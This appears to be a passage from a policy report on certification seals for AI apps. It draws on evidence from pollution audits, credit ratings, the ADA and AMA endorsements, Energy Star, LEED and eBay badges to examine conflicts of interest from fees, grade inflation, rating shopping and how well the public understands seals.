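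Two results suggest what the parts of the reform did separately, although neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently re-checked one of their plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. The researchers call this second result tentative, but it matters for AI seals because a certifier's sponsor could order surprise re-tests without finding anyone new to pay the fees.

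The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against benefits from cleaner air and water that the researchers put, very roughly, at $7,300.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers

A change in the bond market better isolates the effect of who pays. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), for their ratings until Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970 and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

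When only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy or safer bonds can't easily explain why S&P caught up, because either should have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

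The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it still lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. A more recent study, summarised by the journal Review of Finance, similarly found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of security was earning them the most at the time.

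Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. An issuer with a contract may tell the agency things that outsiders don't know, so S&P's earlier ratings could have been too low. Bias and better information may each explain part of the rise in ratings. Better information would explain the improved accuracy, but it would explain the link with fees only if S&P also had the most to learn about the bonds with higher fees.

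Apps present a similar ambiguity. A developer that pays a certifier may also show it source code, incident logs and contracts with advertisers, which an uninvited tester would not see. This access probably matters most for privacy seals.

### A certifier tempted by a bribe

In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) uses a mathematical model to work out when a certifier paid by applicants will turn down a bribe. The market is the one from the earlier discussion of Lizzeri's work, where quality ranges from 0 to 1 and the certifier publishes exact scores. At a fee of p, apps with quality above 2p apply, and the rest sell for their average quality, p. If testing is free, the certifier therefore expects to earn p × (1 − 2p) from each app that comes to market.

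Now the certifier can secretly offer a developer a false score of 1. With that score a poor app sells for 1 instead of p, so its developer would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. Buyers discover the real quality when they use the app, and they never trust the certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future income is worth at least as much as the bribe:

**δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × (1 − 2p) ≥ 1 − p**

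The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that the certifier will earn from the next app. If δ is 0.9, a dollar from every future app is worth $9 now. A certifier that charges 1/4 expects to earn 1/8 per app, so its future fees are worth 9/8, or 1.125, today. The largest bribe is 0.75, so it earns more by staying honest. If it charges only 0.05, its future fees are worth about 0.41 and the largest bribe is 0.95, so it cheats. The lowest fee that keeps it honest is about 0.13. In Gujarat, competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly, so an honest auditor had little future income to protect.

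Raising the fee helps keep the certifier honest only up to a point, because a very high fee drives applicants away. But if the certifier cares somewhat less about the future, the most profitable fee, 1/4, may be too low to keep it honest, even though a slightly higher fee would. In this model, a certifier that earns large profits isn't necessarily exploiting anyone, since it would lose those profits by cheating.

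In the model, large certifiers are also easier to keep honest. If two certifiers share the market equally at a fee of 1/4, each one's future business is worth only about 0.56. The bribe is still 0.75, because it depends on what one false score is worth to one developer. With δ at 0.9, no fee would keep both certifiers honest, although a single certifier serving the whole market could be. Strausz uses the same reasoning to explain why developers don't vouch for themselves. If ten developers took turns to release an app, each would wait a long time to benefit from a good reputation, and would be truthful only if δ were at least 0.96.

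All this depends on buyers discovering false scores. Strausz assumes they always do, but users of a mental-health chatbot may never find out. If buyers discover only one false score in ten, the expected loss to a certifier with the whole market falls from 1.125 to about 0.11, well below the 0.75 bribe. A higher fee wouldn't make up for the lower risk of discovery, but regular tests by outsiders could.

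Size and high profits haven't always prevented biased ratings, even where failures are public. S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

### The dentists' verdict on Crest

Professional associations have a lot to lose when they certify products, because their reputations took decades to build. The American Dental Association (ADA) used its reputation well in 1960, when it recognised Crest toothpaste as effective against tooth decay.

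Industry paid for much of the evidence. Procter & Gamble, Crest's maker, funded the laboratory of Joseph Muhler, a dentist at Indiana University who was looking for a form of fluoride that would still work in toothpaste. American Chemical Society's *Crest* describes a deal that gave Muhler, the research team and the university a share of the patent income. Unusually large trials began in 1951. By 1955 researchers had examined more than 9,000 mouths, taken over 60,000 X-rays and found a third fewer cavities with the new toothpaste than in the comparison group. The ADA's Council on Dental Therapeutics reviewed clinical studies over the next five years before giving its verdict.

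The ADA didn't run the fluoride toothpaste trials itself, and the scientist who asked for its recognition stood to gain from a favourable answer. But the trials counted cavities against a comparison group, so the result was hard to fake and others could repeat it. Fluoride toothpaste has since become a standard protection against decay. The American Chemical Society's history describes Procter & Gamble's spending in some detail and mentions no payment to the ADA for the 1960 statement.

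After receiving the seal, Crest doubled its sales within a year and overtook Colgate as the best-selling toothpaste in the United States, according to Time's *Advertising*. Rivals hurried to develop fluoride toothpastes, and fluoride brands' share of total sales rose from 12% to 35% in four years. In this case the seal sold the product because it informed buyers, and it also pushed competitors to improve theirs.

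The American Dental Association (ADA) now charges companies directly when they apply for its Seal of Acceptance. A 2016 Associated Press report, carried by CBS News, put the price at $14,500 for an evaluation and $3,500 a year after approval. The seal lasts five years before a company has to renew it (Nguyen, 2022, *What does it take to earn the American Dental Association Seal*). If the yearly fee applied for all five years, the ADA collected $32,000 from a product it approved and $14,500 from one it refused, so more than half the income from a successful applicant depended on the verdict. An undated ADA application form, *ADA Seal of Acceptance*, lists a fee of $20,000 per product, due before the review starts, and no yearly fee.

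The ADA told the Associated Press that it makes no profit from the programme. The AP report's other criticism, that makers of dental floss could design the studies they submitted, may be more serious. An ADA vice-president replied in *ADA VP sees benefit of flossing controversy*, on the dental news site DrBicuspid, that a council of 17 university researchers decides what method and protocol a study must follow. That is a safeguard if the council is strict. A certifier of AI apps would need the same safeguard, because a developer that picks the test conversations for its own chatbot can bias the result without paying anyone.

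### The American Medical Association and Sunbeam

In August 1997 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, agreed to let the appliance maker Sunbeam put its name and seal on products such as thermometers, blood pressure monitors and vaporizers. The AMA hadn't tested any of them, according to Time's *AMA May Kill Endorsement Deal*. In return for the seal, it would get a percentage of sales, which it expected to total millions of dollars. The five-year agreement was exclusive, so competitors couldn't have earned the seal by making a better thermometer.

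Doctors and consumer groups immediately objected to the AMA's deal with Sunbeam. About a week after announcing it, the AMA apologised and said it would accept only enough money to cover the cost of health leaflets in the packaging, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam*. The AMA had planned to spend the royalties on health education, but a spokesman admitted that the public found its motives ambiguous.

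Sunbeam sued after the AMA backed out of their endorsement deal, and the AMA paid about $10 million to settle, including $7.9 million in damages, according to California Healthline's *AMA*. Clinica's *American Medical Association (AMA) executive resigns over product endorsement deal* reported that the AMA's executive vice-president had resigned, the fifth senior official to leave over the affair. Delegates then voted to ban endorsements of products that the AMA doesn't make itself, according to Newton's *Doctors Vote To Ban AMA Endorsements*.

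The Sunbeam case is evidence that a respected professional body can agree to sell its name without testing the products. It isn't evidence that royalties bias test results, because Sunbeam's products might have been good and the AMA withdrew before buyers could rely on its seal. California Healthline reported that, according to the AMA's president-elect, neither the board nor the committees that normally review such projects had authorised the deal. A professional body that certifies apps could reduce this risk by requiring its scientific reviewers to approve every use of the seal.

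Reputation did discipline the AMA within days. That was possible because the AMA had announced the agreement and critics could see that it would be paid without any testing. A lenient pass after a genuine review would have been much harder to spot.

### When applicants' fees are defensible

The best argument for charging applicants is that otherwise nobody may pay for the testing. No family would have funded a trial with thousands of children to choose a toothpaste, and once the result was public, families who hadn't contributed could use it too. The company selling the product has the money and a reason to spend it. A user of a free companion app is even less likely to buy a report on it.

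Payers other than the certified company also have interests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which ratings leaned towards the paying investors' preferences, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P, which charges issuers, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Fitch, which also charges issuers, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Knowing who pays a rater therefore isn't enough to predict how good its ratings are.

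The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This is good evidence that the ratings weren't worthless, but it doesn't rule out inflation. If an agency moved every security up one grade, the order would stay the same but every grade would be too generous. A pass-or-fail seal doesn't give buyers a ranking to use instead, so similar leniency would let more unsound apps through.

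The evidence that reputation guards against bias is mixed. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in Gujarat who were known for accuracy could charge somewhat more, yet false passes were common. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely read them, so it gave auditors little reward for honesty. Bond ratings had more attentive readers, and defaults are public. Jiang and colleagues found a much smaller bias in those ratings.

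Charging applicants is therefore easiest to defend when the certifier faces outside checks like those on UL and no single applicant provides much of its income. A new certifier of AI apps may have a dozen customers, one far larger than the rest, and few people checking its work. Whether it can be trusted despite its fees would then depend mostly on how it charges them.

### Five ways to charge, from least to most risky

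A certifier's temptation to approve a weak app depends on how much it would lose by refusing. The amounts below are invented, cover five years, and exclude the certifier's costs.

| Type of income | Terms | Income lost by refusing the app |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $10,000 before the review, pass or fail | $0 |
| Fee due only on a pass | $10,000 after approval | $10,000 |
| Renewal fees | $5,000 a year to keep the seal | $25,000 |
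| Royalties | 2% of sales of $1 million a year | $100,000 |
| Consulting income | Whatever advice the developer decides to buy | No fixed limit |

Neither the Gujarat trial nor the bond study compared these arrangements, so this ranking is a judgement about incentives. The amounts also matter, since a tiny royalty would tempt a certifier less than a huge fee for passing.

A flat fee is the safest because the certifier has already earned it by the time it gives its verdict. Duflo and colleagues write that in 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to payment up front. But developers can still switch to a more lenient certifier, as they can under California's SB 813. To prevent this, they could pay for the tests through a common fund that assigns certifiers at random, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

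A fee due only on a pass understandably appeals to small developers, who don't want to pay for a failure. But it rewards the certifier for approving apps, and it also encourages developers of unsound apps to apply, since failing is free. In the earlier example based on Akerlof's market, those developers stayed away because they would have paid the fee and probably failed.

Renewal fees repeat that reward every year and give the certifier a reason not to withdraw a seal. TRUSTe's income came from yearly fees of this kind. Certifiers need money for repeat assessments because apps change often, so it is better to charge for each new review in advance, whatever its result. In Strausz's model, renewals from other customers also help to keep a certifier honest, because it would lose them in a scandal. The danger arises when one customer's renewals are worth more to the certifier than its own reputation.

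Royalties give the certifier a stake in the product's sales. A companion app that manipulated lonely users into paying for longer conversations would earn its certifier more than one that encouraged them to log off. The certifier would also lose the most royalties by withdrawing its seal from the most popular app, where a fault would affect the most people.

Consulting comes last because the developer can decide how much to spend after seeing how lenient the certifier is, and users are unlikely to hear about it. The certifier may also have to judge work that it recommended. Strausz mentions the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's false accounts and allegedly received lucrative extra contracts in exchange. A dollar of consulting income is a less efficient bribe than a dollar of royalties, though, because the certifier has to do some work for it.

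Strausz also warns that a ban on consulting could backfire. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States, which reduced the future income an honest auditor stood to lose. This argument is reasonable for income in general but weak when the company that needs a pass also buys the advice. A certifier of AI apps could keep most of the benefit by selling advice only to developers whose apps it doesn't certify.

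## Do certifiers grow lenient and grades rise?

A certifier that charges a flat fee before the review has less reason to approve a weak app, but it can still become more lenient over the years. Grade inflation is a rise in passes or grades without a matching rise in quality. It is hard to recognise because passes also rise when applicants improve, and a certifier whose pass rate has gone from 60% to 90% will say that its applicants got better.

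Researchers have studied several causes of grade inflation: certifiers compete for applicants, applicants show only their better verdicts, nobody checks the evidence, and applicants do just enough to clear a threshold. All but the first can inflate grades even when the certifier is honest.

### When a strict rater can lose business

S&P and Moody's dominated US corporate bond ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, began to expand. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Many regulators and investors had hoped that more competition would make ratings better. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this by comparing industries where Fitch grew quickly with industries where it grew slowly. For example, Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in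 the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport.

Where Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of moving one firm in five up a step, such as from A− to A. With controls for each firm's finances, the figure was about one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker. The rise was larger for firms with a lot of debt, which had the most to gain from a good rating.

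The higher ratings matter more because they also separated safe firms from risky ones less well. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low. In one of Becker and Milbourn's analyses, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

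Becker and Milbourn think competition gave the rating agencies less reason to protect their reputations, much as a second certifier does in Strausz's model of bribery. Slow feedback on bonds weakens that reason further, because agencies rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*. They also used Fitch's share to measure competition, but found no relation with ratings after allowing for hidden differences between industries. If something about an industry both attracted Fitch and lifted ratings, competition would appear to have raised ratings even if it hadn't. Becker and Milbourn had looked for such a factor and found that Fitch's growth didn't follow borrowing or profits in an industry, but checks like this can't rule out every possible factor.

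Evidence from outside the United States leans towards Becker and Milbourn but is not conclusive. HKUST's *market power and credit ratings globally and japan* (2023) summarises a study of firms in many countries, in which the global agencies gave more inflated ratings after they lost market power. For government debt, the pattern depended on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened any tendency to inflate. New competitors don't always lower standards, however. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings in which the arrival of a second agency made ratings more informative.

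### Emissions tests in New York

Car inspections give clearer evidence, partly because there are so many of them. New York State licenses garages, petrol stations and dealers to test vehicle emissions, and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't win customers with a cheaper test, and most drivers want their car to pass. Drivers also bring the garage repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

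Stations with more rivals passed a larger share of cars. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, that increase amounts to about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had around three times the average effect.

Busy districts differ from quiet ones in many ways, which makes a comparison like this difficult. Bennett and colleagues had a good check in 442 stations that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans, and had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations didn't rise with the number of nearby competitors. Competition also didn't affect the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around after a failure.

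Another comparison suggests that the stations did this by erasing fault codes, which a modern car's computer stores. After a mechanic erases them, the computer lists some of its checks as unfinished until someone has driven the car for a while. Inspectors may accept two unfinished checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on later models, so erasing the codes is more likely to work on the older cars. Each additional competing station raised the pass rate for the older cars by 0.25 percentage points but made practically no difference for the newer ones. Competition may therefore be less likely to make testers lenient when the test leaves them little room to manipulate the result.

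New stations responded most to competition. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate at a station in its first year by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.07 at established stations. New stations had few loyal customers, and roughly three quarters of them closed within two years. Those with no rival nearby were a little stricter than average, so inexperience alone doesn't explain why new stations with rivals were lenient. Most certifiers of AI apps are also new and will be competing for their first customers.

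But competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies cited by Bennett and colleagues estimated that, in an older kind of emissions test, between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. A garage with no nearby rivals still wants the driver's repair business. Giving one AI certifier a monopoly would therefore remove only some of the pressure to be lenient, and the monopolist could charge more.

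### Two honest raters and a developer who picks

Grades can also rise through rating shopping, even when every certifier is honest and none has changed its standard. Sellers choose the certifier they expect to give the best verdict, or show only the favourable verdicts.

Suppose an app's true quality is 60 out of 100. Two certifiers assess it honestly but imperfectly. Each is equally likely to score it 50 or 70, independently of the other, so each is right on average. The developer pays both and publishes the better score. Both certifiers give 50 only one time in four, so the public sees a 70 the other three times. The average published score is therefore 65.

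If the app were harder to assess, each certifier might give it either 40 or 80. Each could still truthfully show that its own scores average 60, but the average published score would rise to 70. Doubling the certifiers' errors would double the inflation.

In 2009, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modeled financial products whose sellers choose which ratings to publish. The raters are truthful, but published ratings become more biased as the products become more complex, because honest raters disagree more and the seller has a wider range of ratings to choose from. Buyers can allow for the bias if they know how many ratings the seller requested, but not if they take the published rating at face value.

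Pass-or-fail seals have a similar problem. The table uses the example market from the beginning of the report, where 800 of 1,000 apps are sound and a certifier passes 80% of the sound apps and 20% of the unsound ones. Here, each developer applies to one certifier after another, up to the number shown, until one approves its app. We assume the certifiers' errors are independent.

| Certifiers a developer will try | Sound apps that get a seal | Unsound apps that get a seal | Chance that a sealed app is sound |
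|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 91% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 86% |

With five certifiers to try, two thirds of the unsound apps get a seal, and an app with a seal is only slightly more likely to be sound than the 80% a user could have assumed without it. Real certifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, so an unsound app rejected by one would be more likely to be rejected by the next. That would limit what it gains from each further attempt.

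*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds raters who may lie. In its model, the issuer sees each proposed rating and pays only for those it wants published. A rater that exaggerates earns a fee now but loses some reputation if the investment later fails. Some investors recognize exaggeration, while others trust every rating. Over a wide range of conditions, the market works better with one rater than with two. A second rater could in principle give investors more information, but it also lets the issuer shop for a favorable rating. In a two-period version where reputation develops within the model, the market always works better with one rater.

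In this model, raters exaggerate more when many buyers are trusting and when failures are less likely to expose the exaggeration, as in a boom. They also exaggerate more for large or repeat customers. Few people who download a companion app will study a certifier's record first, so many of them would presumably be trusting buyers. Certifiers could also exaggerate more safely than the raters in the model, because a chatbot's failures are less public than a bond's default.

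Bolton and colleagues examine three remedies. The first is to pay raters before the verdict, which removes the reward for exaggerating. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so the second is to require raters to publish every rating they produce. Raters whose fee is guaranteed may become careless, so the third is to supervise their methods. All three would be easy to write into the rules of an AI seal. Developers would like the publication rule least, because it would make failed applications public.

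How much developers of AI apps will shop among certifiers depends on what the seal covers. Two certifiers checking whether an app encrypts stored messages should nearly always agree. If they are testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, they may write different conversations, disagree about what a good reply is, and get different replies even when they type identical words. Verdicts on crisis handling and manipulation will therefore vary a lot between competent certifiers. If the first certifier allows retests without requiring any fixes, a developer might not even need a second one.

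Shopping for a favourable verdict also depends on whether a developer can prevent a bad one from being issued. Becker and Milbourn point out that shopping is difficult with ordinary corporate bonds, since S&P and Moody's have enough public information to rate almost all of them whether or not the issuer pays. Issuers of complex mortgage products could avoid a rating by withholding information. Bolton and colleagues quote a president of Moody's as acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." Outsiders can likewise test a chatbot's crisis handling without the developer's help, but not its treatment of stored conversations. Developers can therefore suppress unfavourable verdicts more easily on privacy, although crisis handling gives them more varied verdicts to choose from.

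### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, had neither of these problems in its first two decades. Two federal agencies ran it and didn't compete with anyone for applicants. But they hardly checked what applicants wrote.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star label by inventing four companies and 20 products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of the products got the label, two didn't, and three had received no answer when the investigation ended. One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes. Nobody questioned an invented heat pump that was supposedly more efficient than any product on the official list. Real companies contacted two of the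 invented firms to buy their products because they had seen the firms listed as Energy Star partners.

Independent verification could work, but only four of the 20 products needed it. In two of those cases, Energy Star had chosen the verifying firm itself, and GAO judged the control effective. In another, the investigators got past the requirement just by certifying that their product met an ozone safety standard.

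GAO's test shows what a dishonest company could do, but most applicants were presumably real companies with real refrigerators to sell. GAO had also written specifications that met the programme's requirements, so even an official who read the forms carefully would have had to ask whether the products existed. Officials replied that they relied on tests of products already in shops and on manufacturers reporting each other. GAO didn't examine either safeguard. Competitors' complaints had led to a 2008 agreement between the Department of Energy and LG on how to test certain refrigerators. But in 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency's own inspector general had found no evidence that self-certification was effective.

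The ENERGY STAR programme changed quickly. From 2011, according to the US Department of Energy (DOE 2013), manufacturers had to have their products certified by a recognised independent body, based on data from a recognised laboratory. The certification bodies must also retest at least 10% of certified basic models every year. The Environmental Protection Agency can nominate up to half of the products to be retested, which lets officials check those they suspect. The certification body selects the rest at random to give a fair estimate of how often certified products fail.

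The new system may let manufacturers shop for a lenient certifier, since ENERGY STAR now has more than twenty certification bodies and more than 500 recognised laboratories. This is limited because every certifier works to the same published specification and a federal agency oversees them all. An AI seal that accepts a developer's written description of its crisis procedures is closer to the ENERGY STAR of 2009. The seal's certifier could test whether false descriptions get approved by submitting an invented app.

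By 2010, the Department of Energy's inspector general and Consumer Reports had found that the Energy Star label was no longer limited to the most efficient products in some categories. This can happen even if certifiers don't become more lenient. If most refrigerators improve and the standard stays the same, nearly all of them will qualify. The label is still accurate, but it no longer helps buyers choose between them.

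### Just enough points

Many seals reduce a long list of measurements to a few levels, so applicants pay attention to the cutoffs. The green-building scheme LEED awards points for features such as efficient heating and good transport links. In the version introduced in 2009, a building needs 50 points for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum.

*Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) found that buildings cluster just above the cut-offs for LEED certification levels and are scarce just below them. A building with 59 points saves about as much energy as one with 60, the cut-off for Gold, so builders who cared only about running costs would have no reason to aim for 60. The clustering is therefore good evidence that builders want the Gold plaque for its marketing value.

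But the extra points may also represent real improvements. A builder who expected 57 points and added better insulation to reach 60 has put up a better building, whatever the motive. Matisoff and colleagues conclude that the marketing value of certification leads organisations to build greener, which is a modest form of the improvement effect. How much users benefit depends on which points the builder chose, since the cheapest points to earn may not be the most useful.

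Scores clustered just above a threshold could mean that builders made improvements to reach it, or that assessors were generous with borderline cases or made up results. Telling these apart requires a second measurement. In Gujarat, auditors' dust readings also clustered just inside the legal limit, and re-checks showed that many were false.

Developers of AI apps could work on raising their scores without making the apps much more useful. Suppose a certifier requires a score of 80% on a set of test conversations and a developer's chatbot gets 77%. The developer could pass by retraining the chatbot to recognise distress better, or by adding a fixed reply with a hotline number for a dozen phrases that the test is likely to contain. Certifiers could discourage the second approach by keeping the test conversations secret and changing them often. They could also publish the score next to the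 certification level, so that users can see when a chatbot has only just passed.

### Why marketplace scores creep upwards

Ratings rise even in online marketplaces, where the raters are ordinary customers who aren't paid for a favourable verdict and don't compete with other raters. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. Average public ratings rose by about one star, on a five-star scale, in roughly a decade.

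Freelancers may have got better at their jobs, but this explains only part of the rise. The website also asked employers for private ratings, which freelancers couldn't trace to a particular employer, and these didn't show the same increase. When the website began showing future employers a summary of the private ratings, those ratings started to rise as well.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the inflation to employers' reluctance to harm the people they rate. Once most freelancers have five stars, a freelancer can lose work over a four-star rating, so a considerate employer gives five. That raises the average further and makes four stars even more damaging. Each generous rating makes the scores less useful to the next employer, even though nobody is corrupt.

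A professional certifier's staff could grow lenient in the same way. If nearly every applicant has passed so far, refusing one looks like an accusation, and the reviewer may have spent months in friendly correspondence with a small company that a refusal would hurt. Judging by the private ratings, a partial remedy would be to have some staff deal with the applicant and others score the tests separately, without knowing which company they are judging.

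### Raising the bar on eBay

Certifiers can also raise their standards. In 2009 eBay replaced its Powerseller badge with a Top Rated Seller badge that was considerably harder to earn, and many sellers lost their badge. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis, 2023) studies the change using several hundred product categories that it affected to different degrees.

Simple arithmetic helps explain their results. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers see only whether a seller has a badge.

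| Badge requires quality above | Average with the badge | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Raising the standard for a badge increases average quality among both badged and unbadged sellers, because the sellers who lose the badge were the worst of those who had it but are better than those who never did. Buyers should now trust badged sellers more and think better of the others too. Sellers with quality between 0.5 and 0.8 are worse off, because buyers used to assume their quality was 0.75 and now assume it is 0.40.

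A stricter badge gives two kinds of newcomers a reason to join. Excellent sellers can earn a badge that now means more, and poor ones can blend in with unbadged sellers, who are now better on average. Hui and colleagues found that more new sellers entered the categories where the badge had become scarcer, and that these newcomers included more very good and more very bad sellers. So a stricter seal can attract better apps, but it may leave the apps without a seal more mixed in quality.

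eBay could do this because it owned the marketplace. Sellers who lost the badge had few places to go with as many buyers, and eBay's income came mainly from sales, not from the badge. A certifier of AI apps that lives on applicants' fees would be telling a large share of its customers that they no longer qualify, while a rival offered to keep them. An app store that issued its own badge would be in a much better position to raise the bar.

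A badge's effects depend on which criteria it uses as well as how strict they are. Hui, Jin and Liu studied another revision of the eBay badge in *Designing Quality Certificates* (2025). In 2016 eBay dropped most buyer reports from the criteria and gave more weight to things sellers control directly, such as shipping on time. Buyers are harsher in some product categories than in others, so the old badge had been harder to earn in those categories for reasons unrelated to the seller. Under the new rules, the share of sellers with a badge became more similar across categories, and sellers improved on the measures that counted. Some improved just enough to qualify, much like the builders with 60 points. Sales also became more concentrated among large sellers.

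A certifier can measure what a seller does or how its customers fare. Results matter more to customers, but they depend partly on luck, and inflated customer ratings don't capture them well. Users' ratings would be an especially weak basis for certifying a credence good such as a mental-health chatbot, whose quality is hard to judge even after using it. A certifier could instead check what the developer does, such as whether a trained person reviews conversations that the system flags. It would then have to watch for developers who do this but neglect whatever it doesn't check.

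### Signs that an outsider could measure

A journalist or a rival can look for inflation without access to a certifier's files, provided the certifier publishes some basic figures.

| Sign | What would suggest leniency | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | It rises while the written standard stays the same | Applicants improved, or weak ones stopped applying |
| Share at the top grade | It grows until most products have it | Products outgrew an old standard |
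| Revocations | Hardly any in many years | Members behave well, or fix faults when asked |
| Agreement with independent tests | Sealed products fail more often than the certifier's results imply | The tester applied a different standard, or the product has changed |

The pass rate is the easiest of these measures to obtain but the hardest to interpret. APA Labs had not refused any applicant when its managing director was interviewed, which could mean that it was lenient or that it helped applicants meet its standards. Readers could judge this better if they knew how many applicants failed at the first attempt, what those applicants then changed, and how many gave up.

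If a certifier never withdraws a seal, its members may all comply, but it is more likely that the certifier isn't checking them. TRUSTe reported two revocations in ten years. For comparison, New York's authorities inspected emissions stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109, according to Bennett and colleagues.

Independent tests are the best evidence because the certifier doesn't control them, and they needn't be large. Suppose a certifier says that 95% of the apps with its seal meet its standard. An outsider picks 20 of them at random, applies the same standard, and finds that five fail. If the 95% figure were right, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 400 such samples. The outsider should repeat any borderline tests, since a chatbot may answer differently the next day. The outsider should also test some apps without the seal.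 If five in 20 of the unsealed apps fail too, the certifier has been too generous and there is no sign that its seal helps users choose.

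## Do people notice seals and understand them?

Even a strict certifier can't help people who overlook its seal or misunderstand it. Suppose 40% of visitors to an app store notice a privacy seal on a companion app. Half of them know that it covers only privacy, and the other half think it means the app is safe in every way. If half of each group install the app because of the seal, the developer gains 10% of all visitors as users from each group, but only those who understood the seal based their choice on what the certifier checked.

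### How a seal becomes familiar

About nine in ten people recognise the Energy Star label when they see it, according to household surveys by the Consortium for Energy Efficiency, a group of American energy-saving programmes. Reaching that level took decades, with the backing of the federal government. Recognition is weak evidence that a label is accurate, since most households already knew Energy Star when federal investigators got its approval for a petrol-powered alarm clock.

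New seals for AI apps start with almost no public recognition. Experiments on them can't show how many people would notice one in a shop, because researchers normally put the seal in the middle of the screen and explain it. Even then, participants may ignore it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested labels on an automated financial adviser and acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether participants had taken in or used the labels.

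The 12 people whom Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* raised the issue of familiarity. One thought a label could have an impact if many companies used it. Another complained that there were now 20 labels for organic food and that shoppers could hardly tell them apart. A third said they often did not read such messages at all. If several certifiers launch AI seals at once, each seal may make the others harder to recognise.

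A new seal can avoid some of this by using a name people already know. Tausch and colleagues chose TÜV, which Germans know for its car inspections, although TÜV's AI laboratory wasn't yet certifying AI systems. APA Labs' badge similarly benefits from the American Psychological Association's name. But people who know the name may assume the new seal involves the same kind of check as the old one.

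### What people think a seal covers

The Swiss interviews used the Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria in four categories. Scharowski and colleagues asked people what they expected each category to mean and compared their answers with the label's definitions.

| Category | Interviewees whose expectation matched the definition |
|---|---|
| Security | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | 9 of 12 |
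| Reliability | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | 2 of 12 |

A sample of twelve people, five of them students, is too small for precise percentages, but the order makes sense. Most people have a rough idea of what it means to keep data secure. Few would guess from the name that "fair user interaction" covers equal treatment of users and a ban on using their data to charge them different prices. A seal for apps that don't manipulate their users would probably be hard to understand too, because people disagree about what separates persuasion from manipulation.

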